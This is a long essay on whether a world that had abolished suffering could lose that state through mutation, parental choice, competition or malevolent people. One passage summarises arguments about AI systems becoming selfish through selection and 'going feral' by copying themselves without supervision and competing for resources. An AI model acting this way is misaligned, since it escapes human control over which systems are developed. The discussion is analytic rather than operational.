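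Mutations that disable pain genes could matter more than those that restore them, because genes are easier to break than to repair. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a case report and literature review with the same main title as Cox and colleagues' paper, counts 28 different SCN9A mutations in people who can't feel pain. If abolition consisted only of broken pain genes, random mutation would mostly help to preserve it.

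Pearce's plan also depends on some genes continuing to work, including extra copies that raise mood and whatever produces the painless alarm. Suppose damage to any of 1,000 bases would disable one of these genes. At the same mutation rate, 200,000 newly broken copies would arise in each generation, a thousand times as many as in the reversion example. A second, intact copy would protect most carriers. But a child with two broken copies might feel low or bite through her tongue even if none of her pain genes had been restored, and inspectors looking only for old sequences would miss her.

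### What parents would choose

Pearce expects people to take over from blind selection long before it could restore suffering. On an internet philosophy forum, he predicted that once parents can choose their children's genes, selection against the "nastier" variants will be at least as severe as selection against cystic fibrosis. If he's right, a mutation that restored pain would rarely get past the first generation, because parents who saw it in an embryo would correct it.

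This assumes that parents would choose happiness. On HedWeb, Pearce considers the objection that "pushy" parents will instead choose genes that make their children clever, attractive, driven and successful. He replies that ambitious parents will still choose happier children, because happiness goes with social dominance and success, while depressed or anxious children can't compete. He adds that even parents who cared no more about mood than about eye colour would choose the higher mood setting, and that cheerful children are more rewarding to raise.

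The reply is convincing for depression, which few ambitious parents would want in a child. It is weaker for unpleasant feelings that come and go. Someone who is cheerful nearly all the time but dreads failing an exam may work harder than someone who would feel only slightly less happy after failing. Pearce's evidence is a correlation among people alive today, all of whom can suffer, so it can't show whether a child whose mood ranges from +70 to +100 would outcompete one whose mood ranges from -2 to +100.

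If dread did help, parents could end up with a result none of them wanted. A child with a slight fear of failure might get a university place that would otherwise have gone to another child. If every child had the fear, the number of places would be the same and everyone would be worse off. Each parent would still have a reason not to remove the fear from their own child while other children kept it.

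In his reply about defectors, Pearce argues that even if people are selfish and happiness makes them vulnerable, everyone has an interest in making sure that everyone else is happy and well disposed. That is true, but it doesn't give parents a reason to choose the same for their own child. To address this, Pearce suggests that society might make reproductive decisions collectively, which amounts to replacing parental choice with regulation. He admits that his argument is "scenario-spinning, not true game-theoretic modelling".

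### Reproduction without editing

Some parents won't edit their children's genes, either because they object on religious or ideological grounds or because the pregnancy was unplanned. Pearce concedes on HedWeb that some suffering will persist as long as parents have children this way.

Some edits could lose their effect in the first generation of children with one unedited parent. If abolition relied on breaking both copies of SCN9A, each of these children would inherit a working copy from the unedited parent and would feel pain. A dominant edit, which works from a single copy, would protect them if the edited parent had it on both chromosomes, but some of the grandchildren might not inherit it.

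Unedited groups could also grow faster than mutations spread. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1 per cent of people refuse editing, have 10 per cent more children than everyone else, and keep those children in the group. They would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years.

Pearce makes essentially this argument against antinatalists, who think people shouldn't have children. He told the forum that staying childless only selects against whatever disposes people to become antinatalists, and he thinks this defeats their position. The same argument would count against his own position if people who edited their children had smaller families than people who didn't. But children often leave the groups they grow up in, and some might choose treatment as adults.

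Pearce's solution depends on the end of ageing, which he thinks might take 100 to 500 years. If people stop dying of old age and keep having children at will, they will eventually run out of room. Every society without ageing will therefore have to control reproduction, whether or not it cares about suffering. Once births need planning and permission, nobody will carelessly have a child who suffers, and creating one deliberately would take what he calls "an implausible measure of premeditation".

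A government could limit how many children people have without controlling their genes, for example by giving every couple a permit for one child and leaving decisions about the child's genes to the parents. Pearce accepts that his argument doesn't prove that a society without ageing would also design happier people, and he deliberately doesn't say who would regulate reproduction or how.

He acknowledges that most people want children and that limits on having them would cause widespread distress, so he suggests using drugs or genes to reduce the desire. He asks who would do this, but leaves the question open. The solution would require an authority to decide who may have children, and perhaps who may want them, which is very different from the voluntary project he usually describes.

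It also works only if the authority covers everyone. A colony that refused to take part could keep its old genomes and grow while everyone else's numbers stayed fixed.

### Competition between societies

A society that controlled every birth might still have rivals that didn't. The essayist Tomasik (2016) thinks this is a serious problem for Pearce, whose work persuaded Tomasik to make reducing suffering his priority. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, he argues that if suffering gives people any competitive edge, those who keep it may have an economic as well as an evolutionary advantage. He thinks suffering may well give them an edge, since evolution produced both happiness and suffering rather than gradients of bliss.

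That is only modest evidence. Evolution works by small changes to whatever already exists, so a well-designed alternative to pain may never have arisen. Suffering was good enough for animals to survive and reproduce, but that doesn't mean it is better than anything an engineer could build.

Tomasik's argument about the economic advantage is stronger, because the relative sizes of economies can change much faster than gene frequencies. If two societies start at the same size and one grows 1 percentage point faster each year, it will be about a thousand times larger after 700 years. With the same advantage per generation instead of per year, reaching that gap would take more than 17,000 years. A painless society could therefore lose its influence or independence even if its genomes had not changed.

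People in a society that had abolished suffering might also choose to bring it back. Suppose a shipping company whose staff don't suffer keeps losing contracts to a foreign firm whose staff worry about deadlines. Owners who dislike anxiety might still consider restoring it if they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it explains the other firm's success.

### Competition between machines

Tomasik doesn't work on Pearce's project mainly because he expects machines to replace biological life within a few hundred years, which would leave Pearce's genetic safeguards with little to protect. Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, but Tomasik argues that even a small chance matters because there could be so many more machine minds than animals. If digital minds can't suffer, competition among them couldn't bring suffering back.

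In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines a world without a singleton (a single decision-making agency at the highest level), where minds can copy and modify themselves. Minds that spend all their resources on growth and copying gradually displace those that spend some on things like humour, love, art and play.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the winning minds do nothing but work, because leisure no longer helps them compete. In another, they hand over more and more of their mental tasks to specialised modules until nobody is conscious. He wants to avoid both, and argues that in some conditions only a singleton could do so. The second outcome, however, wouldn't undo the abolition of suffering, because a world of unconscious modules would contain no suffering, even though it would have lost everything of value.

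It is harder to say whether the tireless workers would suffer. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses emulations, which are minds made by copying a human brain into a computer. Bostrom warns readers not to imagine how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, because an emulation might feel differently about that life. Competition would favour whichever feelings go with the best work, and those could as easily be love of the job as dread of failure.

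The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* sets out his argument and replies to it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive and multiply better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features that work. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects selfish AIs to win.

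Boudry and Friederich accept the conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They call AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, copy and release, and point out that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, which makes the process less like natural selection.

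Boudry and Friederich add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They agree that Hendrycks's worry would apply if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money, which they call "going feral".

Their reply is persuasive about selfishness but less reassuring about suffering. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a developer comparing two programs that do the same work equally well might not be able to tell that one of them is in distress, and so couldn't select against it. Breeders have also tolerated suffering they could see. Farmers control the reproduction of broiler chickens completely, and have bred them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking.

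### When competition would favour suffering

If the competitors can suffer at all, competition would favour suffering only if minds that suffer outperformed the best painless design available to their rivals, after counting the resources each takes to build and run. Suffering could be useful without meeting this condition, because Pearce's gradients might be just as useful. The advantage would also have to last, and the anxious firm would lose its lead if engineers could copy whatever made its staff more careful and leave out the anxiety.

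No one has shown that suffering has a permanent advantage over an engineered replacement. People born without the ability to feel pain are at a disadvantage, but they have had no engineered replacement for it. Tomasik's evolutionary argument covers only the alternatives to suffering that natural selection happened to produce. On this evidence, a permanent advantage is possible but not especially likely.

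But competition could favor minds that suffer even if their suffering isn't useful. Suppose it becomes possible to copy a human brain into a computer before anyone understands how to remove its capacity for pain. A company that sold the copies immediately would beat one that spent ten years making them unable to feel pain, even if both products did the same work. Factory farms already work like this. Farmers keep hens in crowded cages because giving each hen more space costs money, not because unhappy hens lay better eggs.

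A world that had already abolished suffering would have one advantage, because its existing designs for minds would be painless and keeping them would usually require no sacrifice. The danger would come with each new kind of mind, because someone would have to pay to check whether it could suffer before a competitor put it to work.

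## What malevolence is and where it comes from

Natural selection and competition would restore suffering as a by-product, but a malevolent person could restore it on purpose. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence through four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Many people, for example, enjoy seeing a politician they dislike trip over. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the traits, such as someone who enjoys watching torture or has old friends killed to secure his position.

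### The four traits

Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Machiavellians manipulate and deceive people to gain power or money, and care little whether that is right. Psychopaths are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little empathy or guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain. Researchers writing for the SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, explain that their field distinguishes so many dark traits because people do the same harm for different reasons.

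Four prison governors might all order beatings for different reasons. The narcissist has a prisoner beaten for mocking him. The Machiavellian wants a reputation for discipline that will earn him a promotion. The psychopath finds beatings quicker than other punishments and isn't bothered by them, and the sadist likes to watch. Only the sadist needs a victim who can feel pain. In a painless world the other three could still find admirers, promotions and short cuts, though any of them might bring pain back if it worked better as a threat.

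*On the (number of) aversive traits it takes*, a paper on how dark traits overlap, divides psychopathy into meanness and disinhibition, and counts only meanness as harmful in itself. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard clinical instrument, divides its 20 items in a similar way. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. Cruel people who can't control their tempers tend to end up in prison, whereas one who can plan might spend ten years getting a job at the one laboratory that keeps the old pain genes.

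### Where malevolence ends

Selfish people put their own interests first, but they don't usually want anyone else to be worse off. A participant in the online discussion of the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes this point about "pure conquerors", who want territory and have no reason to make anyone suffer for ever. A conqueror who massacres one city so that the next will surrender is harder to classify. He has no interest in pain itself, but he knows how much he is causing and accepts other people's suffering for his own gain. If that callousness is a lasting part of his character, he is malevolent on Althaus and Baumann's account even though he hates nobody. This kind of malevolence differs from ordinary selfishness in degree, according to how much harm to others a person will accept for a given gain.

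It is harder to separate malevolence from indifference. Suppose an official signs an order to starve prisoners because a minister asked him to, and takes no pleasure in the cruelty. If he would be appalled to see the prisoners, and would have signed an order to feed them just as readily, then obedience and distance explain what he did better than malevolence. If he visits them every week and feels nothing, he is callous in the way that defines psychopathy. The order is the same in both cases. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary volunteers obeyed instructions to give what they believed were severe electric shocks, suggest that officials of the first kind are easy to find.

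Retributivists want suffering too, but only for the guilty. A judge might want a murderer to be in agony for the rest of his life. If new evidence cleared him, a sincere retributivist would want the pain to stop at once, while a sadist would be disappointed. If no such evidence appears, the judge may never learn which she is.

Retribution isn't necessarily milder than sadism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether humanity should create hell if it doesn't exist, how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and how many people deserve it. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent wanted to create hell, chose "forever" and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent gave all three answers. The samples average fewer than 200 people per country,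 so the exact percentages are uncertain, and people who give these answers might not act on them. But far more people gave them than could plausibly be sadists.

The same essay defines ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It can be hard to tell whether a follower is fanatical or malevolent. Two teenage Red Guards in Mao's Cultural Revolution might beat the same teacher, one because she believes he is an enemy of the people and the other because she enjoys hitting him, but both would give the first reason. According to the essay, fanatical leaders are often malignant narcissists, while followers are frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, many of whom can reform. Someone who stops being cruel when she stops believing was a fanatic but probably not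 malevolent. Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together, though. Althaus and Baumann cite several studies in which people with stronger dark traits were more drawn to extremism and political violence.

### The D factor

*The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that the dark traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are substantially correlated, and somewhat more common among men. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all dark traits share a common core, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. According to the definition quoted in Hilbig (2022), people high in D pursue their own advantage while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others" (anything that leaves others worse off), and hold beliefs that justify doing so.

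This definition puts careless, callous and cruel people on a single scale. That may be right for predicting who will cheat or exploit others, but it is less useful for predicting who would restore suffering in a world without it, because people who want others to suffer and people who merely don't mind can both score high.

Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) compares D to the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But a general factor need not have a single cause. People who run fast tend to be able to lift more, though no single organ makes them fit. D could likewise summarise many separate causes that happen to go together, in which case nobody could eliminate malevolence by disabling one thing in the brain. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark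 personality* notes a rival view, that low scores on Honesty-Humility or Agreeableness, two dimensions of ordinary personality, explain the common core better. On that view, malevolence is the low end of a scale that includes everyone.

### What the questionnaires ask

The D questionnaire comes in several lengths, including versions with 70 and 16 statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) gives two examples of dark statements, that nothing matters except one's own pleasure and that anyone who crosses the respondent ends up sorry. Other statements are kind, such as one about finding it hard to see someone suffer, and are scored in reverse, so a 2 counts as a 4. The score is the average. Someone who rated every dark statement 4 and every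 kind one 2 would score 4.0, higher than about 97 per cent of people who have taken the test on the researchers' website.

A self-report questionnaire on dark traits is easy to fake. A candidate for high office can see which answers look bad, strongly disagree with all of them, strongly agree with the rest, and score a perfect 1.0. People can also fool themselves, since a narcissist may sincerely believe he is humanity's benefactor. Some respondents may exaggerate for fun, but people generally have more reason to hide dark traits than to invent them.

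Althaus and Baumann consider asking colleagues and former friends instead, but a charming manipulator may have deceived them too. Brain scans might be harder to cheat, but researchers would have to calibrate them on known psychopaths, most of whom are known because they got caught. *Using a serious game* replaces the questionnaire with a computer game. Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks*, argues that even small improvements in measurement would be worthwhile. So far nobody has shown that any test can reliably catch an intelligent person determined to pass it.

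### How many people are malevolent?

Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths. When they defined psychopathy by the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which heavily weights criminal behaviour, the estimate was 1.2 per cent. Both estimates are rough, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.6 to 7.9 per cent and 0 to 3.7 per cent.

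Narcissistic personality disorder shows more clearly how much prevalence estimates depend on the cut-off. Trull and colleagues (2010) analysed data on 43,093 American adults. They found that 6.2 per cent had the disorder if a diagnosis required five of nine symptoms, with at least one causing problems at work or in social life. Only 1.0 per cent had it if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause distress or impairment. The stricter rule makes sense for a clinic, which exists to help people who are struggling, but it is less useful to anyone worried about power because it excludes narcissists who are doing well.

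Single questions give higher figures still. In 2024, Moshagen and colleagues released answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Almost 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Some respondents may have been thinking of a murderer or a bullying ex-husband, so these answers probably mix sadism with revenge.

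The figures vary this much because nothing in the data marks the point where malevolence begins. If scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off two standard deviations above the average would pick out 2.3 per cent of people, and a cut-off at three would pick out 0.13 per cent. In a population of ten billion, those are about 230 million and 13 million people. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a recent review of research on prisoners, treats even psychopathy as a continuous trait rather than a category. *Reimagining malevolence*, a 2024 primer, favours grouping people by their whole profile of traits, which gives less arbitrary boundaries and can pick out someone who is moderately high on several traits without being extreme on any.

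If malevolence varies continuously, there is no separate class of malevolent people to remove. Even if a government could exclude everyone above a cut-off, the most malevolent person left would differ from the least malevolent person excluded by perhaps one answer on a questionnaire. More people like those excluded would then be born. Similarly, if everyone over two metres tall emigrated, the rest would still have some very tall children, because people of ordinary height carry the same genetic variants in less extreme combinations.

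### What twins and genomes show

Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.45 and those of fraternal twins at 0.25. On the simplest method, heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is twice the gap:

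2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40

The rest of the identical twins' correlation, 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, comes from the shared environment, meaning whatever makes twins who grow up together more alike. The remaining 0.55 of the variation comes from whatever makes even identical twins differ.

These correlations are invented, but the results are typical. Althaus and Baumann attribute about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality in general to genes, 5 to 25 per cent to the shared environment and 35 to 55 per cent to everything else. They also cite Vernon and colleagues (2008), who found that many dark traits are genetically correlated, so some of the same genetic influences raise several of them.

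A heritability of 40 per cent means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in a particular population, not that genes cause 40 per cent of any one person's cruelty. The figure changes with that population's circumstances. If every child in a painless world had an equally good upbringing, heritability would rise without any change in anyone's genes, because upbringing would explain less of the remaining variation. The last component includes measurement error, chance events and new mutations, and Althaus and Baumann describe it as mostly unsystematic. Even if everyone had the genome of one exceptionally kind person, some would therefore be kinder than others.

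Twin studies can't identify the genes involved. Genome-wide association studies look for them by checking many points in many people's DNA for variants that are slightly more common among high scorers. Althaus and Baumann judged in 2020 that such studies of personality were still fairly weak, even with very large samples. They also noted that the UK Biobank, a large medical database, has no data on participants' dark traits, although it records details as minor as their favourite coffee. No genome-wide study has found anything like a gene for malevolence. By contrast, breaking both copies of a single gene, SCN9A, abolishes the ability to feel pain.

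Part of the difficulty may be that these studies normally add up the effects of separate variants, while twin comparisons also pick up effects that depend on a particular combination of variants. Identical twins share that combination, but fraternal twins usually don't. Althaus and Baumann expect the summed effects of separate variants to account for only a small part of personality, which would also make it hard to select against malevolence.

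### Corruption, inequality and violence

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, looked for social causes. They had D scores for 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 people across the 50 American states, all volunteers who took the questionnaire online. They compared these scores with an index of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence from 2000 to 2004, about twenty years earlier. They used older figures to capture the conditions in which many respondents grew up, and to make it less likely that the respondents had caused those conditions.

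People from places with worse conditions had higher scores on average. Nevada, New York and Texas were among the highest-scoring states, and Vermont and Utah among the lowest. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* calls the relationship moderate, but Zettler told BBC Science Focus that it was small though statistically significant (*These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*). Dolan reports that the relationship was stronger among younger people and in more individualistic societies.

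It is much less clear that bad conditions cause malevolence. Countries differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't know how long respondents had lived where they said they did. The questionnaire may also mean different things in different places. If someone in a violent neighbourhood agrees that people who mess with him regret it, he may only be describing how he stays safe. Careless answers could also distort the comparison, because they average out near the middle of the scale and most people score below that. A country with many careless respondents would therefore look more malevolent than it is.

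Other studies suggest that the traits respond differently. *Milieu effects on the Dark Triad traits and their sex differences*, a 2022 comparison of 49 countries, found that narcissism varied with social conditions far more than the other traits did. Higher income and education were associated with less narcissism and more Machiavellianism, but with no difference in psychopathy. It found "erratic" evidence that changes during people's childhoods mattered. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries*, reports links with natural disasters and unbalanced sex ratios. PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* describes a link with weak democracy. Autocracy may teach people to exploit each other, or exploitative people may make democracy harder to keep.

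A painless world would presumably also be rich and peaceful. On this evidence its people might be somewhat less malevolent on average, but there is little reason to expect psychopaths to disappear, and there might even be more Machiavellians.

### Did malevolent leaders cause the worst atrocities?

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people who gained power have done harm out of proportion to their numbers. Millions of people died under Stalin, under Mao and under Hitler. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler ordered a film of the executions of the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

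This doesn't show that their personalities were responsible. Historians look harder for cruelty in leaders who did terrible things, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Political chaos may both cause atrocities and help ruthless people gain power, and power may make people worse. A better comparison is between leaders with roughly the same ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin and did far less harm. That is decent evidence that Stalin himself made a difference, though they also ruled a more settled country.

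*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts more weight on belief. It counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten deadliest account for 68 per cent of those deaths, and the essay identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed. Across all the episodes, fanatical actors account for 69 per cent of deaths, totalitarian regimes for 60 per cent and democracies for less than 3 per cent. By the essay's own account, many of these classifications are debatable.

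The count includes only intentional mass killing, so it can't show that fanaticism does more harm than greed or indifference. It leaves out accidental famines, as well as the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, mostly before 1800. The essay's reason for this limit is that deliberate killing reveals what people want for its own sake, which will matter more as technology gives them greater control over what happens. That is a reasonable way to look for future dangers, but it overstates the role of ideology in past harm. The count also can't separate the effects of belief from those of personality, since Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all fanatical and, very probably, malevolent.

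A sociologist who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thinks it overlooks the harm done by ideologies that seem reasonable. The sociologist's example is Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, where anti-communist purges encouraged by Western governments killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism was to blame. The reply has some merit, but if supporting a massacre is enough to make a liberal state count as fanatical, no massacre could be evidence against the theory. A commenter on *What is malevolence*, an essay on dark traits, takes the objection further and argues that colonialism lasted as long as it was profitable, whatever the colonisers were like as people.

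Institutions largely decide how much one person's character can matter, so institutions and personality aren't really competing explanations. Althaus and Baumann make their claim most confidently about autocracies, where nobody can overrule the leader. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* accepts the historical precedent but finds it unclear how large a problem malevolent individuals are compared with other problems. Even the dictators depended on armies, police forces and millions of supporters, most of whom weren't sadists, which is why ideology explains so much of what they did. Someone who could restore suffering alone, with a gene editor and a file of old sequences, wouldn't have to persuade anyone, so personality would matter more than it did in the twentieth century.

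## Could malevolence be eliminated for good?

If one person with a gene editor could undo the abolition of suffering, a painless society would have good reason to make sure no malevolent person ever got one. It could keep malevolent people out of powerful positions, prevent them from being born, or change their characters with drugs. It could also divide power so that no one person's character mattered much, or have AI systems, whose characters developers can shape directly, guard against a reversal.

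### Screening people for power

Althaus and Baumann hope for a test of malevolence that nobody can cheat. They compare it to a top-secret security clearance, for which officials already interview former spouses and neighbours and read psychiatric records. But even a test that nobody can cheat makes mistakes, and the rarer the trait, the larger the share of people it flags wrongly among all those it flags. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both malevolent and other candidates. It flags 900 of the 1,000 malevolent candidates and 9,900 of the 99,000 others, so only about 8 per cent of the 10,800 people it flags are malevolent.

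A society could tolerate that error rate if failing the screening only barred people from a few dangerous jobs. Of the 89,200 candidates who pass, 100 are malevolent, or about one in 890 instead of one in 100. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if those who failed were imprisoned or forced into treatment, because eleven of them would be harmless for every malevolent one.

Even with only a few dangerous jobs to fill, the test's remaining errors would add up over time. If ten people who had passed the test guarded the last stored pain genes, the chance that at least one of them was malevolent would be about 1 per cent. If a new group of ten took over each generation, the chance of at least one malevolent guard over a hundred generations would be about 67 per cent.

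These figures assume that malevolent people are no more likely than others to apply. Althaus and Baumann think they may be, because narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power. If 10 per cent of the candidates were malevolent, 1,000 of the 82,000 who passed (1.2 per cent) would be malevolent. The test would then do little more than offset malevolent people's greater tendency to apply. Choosing officials by lottery would achieve about as much without a test, since a lottery picks malevolent people only as often as they occur in the population.

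The test would also probably be least accurate for the most dangerous candidates, since they are good at hiding what they are. Experienced politicians have misjudged such people before. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. And whoever ran the test could misuse it, for instance by declaring political opponents psychopaths.

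### Selecting embryos

A society would have to screen candidates for ever, so preventing the birth of malevolent people may seem more permanent. Althaus and Baumann don't advocate genetic enhancement, but they argue that people should use it to make extreme malevolence rarer if they adopt it anyway. Clinics could, for example, discard embryos whose polygenic scores for dark traits are above the 99th percentile. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants.

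Discarding the embryos with the highest genetic scores for malevolence would prevent only a minority of cases, because most malevolent people would grow from embryos with less extreme scores. Suppose malevolence follows a bell curve, and call the top 1 per cent of people malevolent. If the score explained 5 per cent of the differences between people, discarding the top 1 per cent of embryos would prevent only about 4 per cent of cases. If heritability were 40 per cent and the score captured all of it, discarding them would still prevent only about a fifth.

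Shifting the whole population would do more. If selection lowered the average by one standard deviation, about 320,000 people in ten billion would be above the old cut-off of three standard deviations, instead of 13 million. Lowering it by two would still leave about 2,900. Real traits may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so these numbers are only a guide.

Althaus and Baumann also warn that shifting personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good. Very trusting people are easy to exploit, and a little narcissism may help an entrepreneur or a politician. They worry more about a government that labels independence and rebellion "antisocial tendencies" and selects against them, because that could make a totalitarian state very hard to overthrow.

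### Would happier people be kinder?

Pearce's plan would raise everyone's mood, which would probably eliminate some cruelty. The psychologist Roy Baumeister argued that people do harm for four reasons: it serves some other goal, someone has wounded their pride, they believe their cause is right, or they enjoy it. Someone whose mood never falls below +70 might shrug off an insult, so wounded pride would be a weaker motive. But contented people could still hurt others because it was convenient or because they thought God required it.

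Sadism is the hardest case because it is a pleasure. Suppose a man gets +6 from frightening people and +2 from going for a walk. The earlier illustrative formula (1.5 times today's value, plus 85) turns these into +94 and +88. He is now far happier, but his preference for frightening people over walking has grown from four points to six. If nobody around him can feel fear, he has a reason to restore their ability to feel it.

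Pearce can't easily argue that a man at +88 wouldn't take serious risks for another six points, because the gradients of well-being he proposes are supposed to motivate people through such differences. To remove the sadism, engineers would have to change what the man enjoys.

### Moral enhancement

Philosophers call this kind of change moral enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for it in a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They point out that it is easier to harm people than to help them. One person can kill dozens in a few minutes but can rarely save as many, and technology is giving small groups the means to kill millions. But human moral feelings evolved in small communities, and most people still care mainly about their family, their friends and the near future. They doubt that education alone can correct this in time, so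 they want research into drugs and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they argued that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to take it.

The philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He takes his central idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but free to fall. Harris argues that virtue requires a gap between knowing what is right and doing it. If a drug closed that gap, people would behave well without having chosen to, and would deserve no credit. He adds that a moral life needs the same dispositions that lead people into wickedness, such as anger, which can make someone defend a child as well as hit one.

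Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind woman who couldn't bring herself to torture anyone is no less free than a torturer. They accept that some methods would remove freedom, and imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a would-be murderer's mind just before he acts. They think the machine might still be worth the loss of freedom, because people would remain free to do anything except the gravest wrongs.

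Persson and Savulescu are more convincing than Harris about kind people, since most of us don't think less of someone for finding cruelty unthinkable. But Harris's objection exposes a conflict between permanence and the freedom to do serious wrong. Anyone who values that freedom has to accept some risk that a person will use it to restore suffering.

Existing drugs are not nearly effective enough to force that choice. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. Whether that is a moral improvement depends on one's ethics. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that oxytocin, a hormone reputed to promote trust, made people favour their own group. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann knew of no established treatment for malevolence and cited a pessimistic review of attempts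 to treat psychopathy.

Even with a good drug, someone would have to decide what counts as moral, and Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the people deciding would themselves need enhancing. A committee of slave-owners in 1750 might have designed a drug to increase loyalty and obedience and sincerely called it moral enhancement. Each generation could instead make small improvements and leave the next, slightly better one to continue. That might work, but an early mistake could persist, because people whose values it had shaped would be poor judges of it.

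The enhancers might also exempt themselves. If everyone else had taken a treatment that made them trusting and forgiving, a single untreated official would find it easier to seize power than any dictator has so far.

### Why a kind population still needs to check

The same problem would arise without a corrupt official if one untrusting, selfish person were born into a wholly trusting population. Suppose this person gains b from exploiting others when nobody notices, loses c when someone does, and gets caught with probability p. The average gain from exploitation is

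(1 − p) × b − p × c

which is negative only if

p > b / (b + c).

If b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 1/10, so the exploiter gains on average only if people detect less than 10 per cent of exploitation. He gains an average of 0.5 at a detection rate of 5 per cent and loses an average of 0.5 at 15 per cent.

A population that had eliminated malevolence would find it hard to keep detection above the threshold. After a century without a single exploiter, paying inspectors would look like a waste of money, just as parents are tempted to skip vaccinations once a disease has become rare. Detection would then fall, and the next exploiter would do well. If his success also brought him more children or imitators, exploitation would spread, because universal trust isn't evolutionarily stable without enough detection.

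A painless world would also have milder punishments. If the harshest penalty only matched what an exploiter stood to gain, so that b = c = 1, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. Punishment also would not deter someone who wants suffering back badly enough to die for it, so the inspectors would have to stop him before he acted.

Removing malevolence once would not be enough, even among minds that run on computers. Althaus and Baumann suggest screening the people whose brains are copied for the first emulations, because those copies could have enormous influence. They add that competition could change the population later, even if none of the first copies were malevolent.

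### Dividing power

Institutions can limit the damage malevolent people do without identifying them. Althaus and Baumann think many of the best political measures, such as democracy and the separation of powers, already exist for this purpose. If three officials had to agree to open the file of old pain genes, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that all three were would be one in a million. If instead a hundred such people could each open the file alone, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be 63 per cent. But officials' characters are rarely independent, because a malevolent leader can appoint colleagues who resemble him or will obey him.

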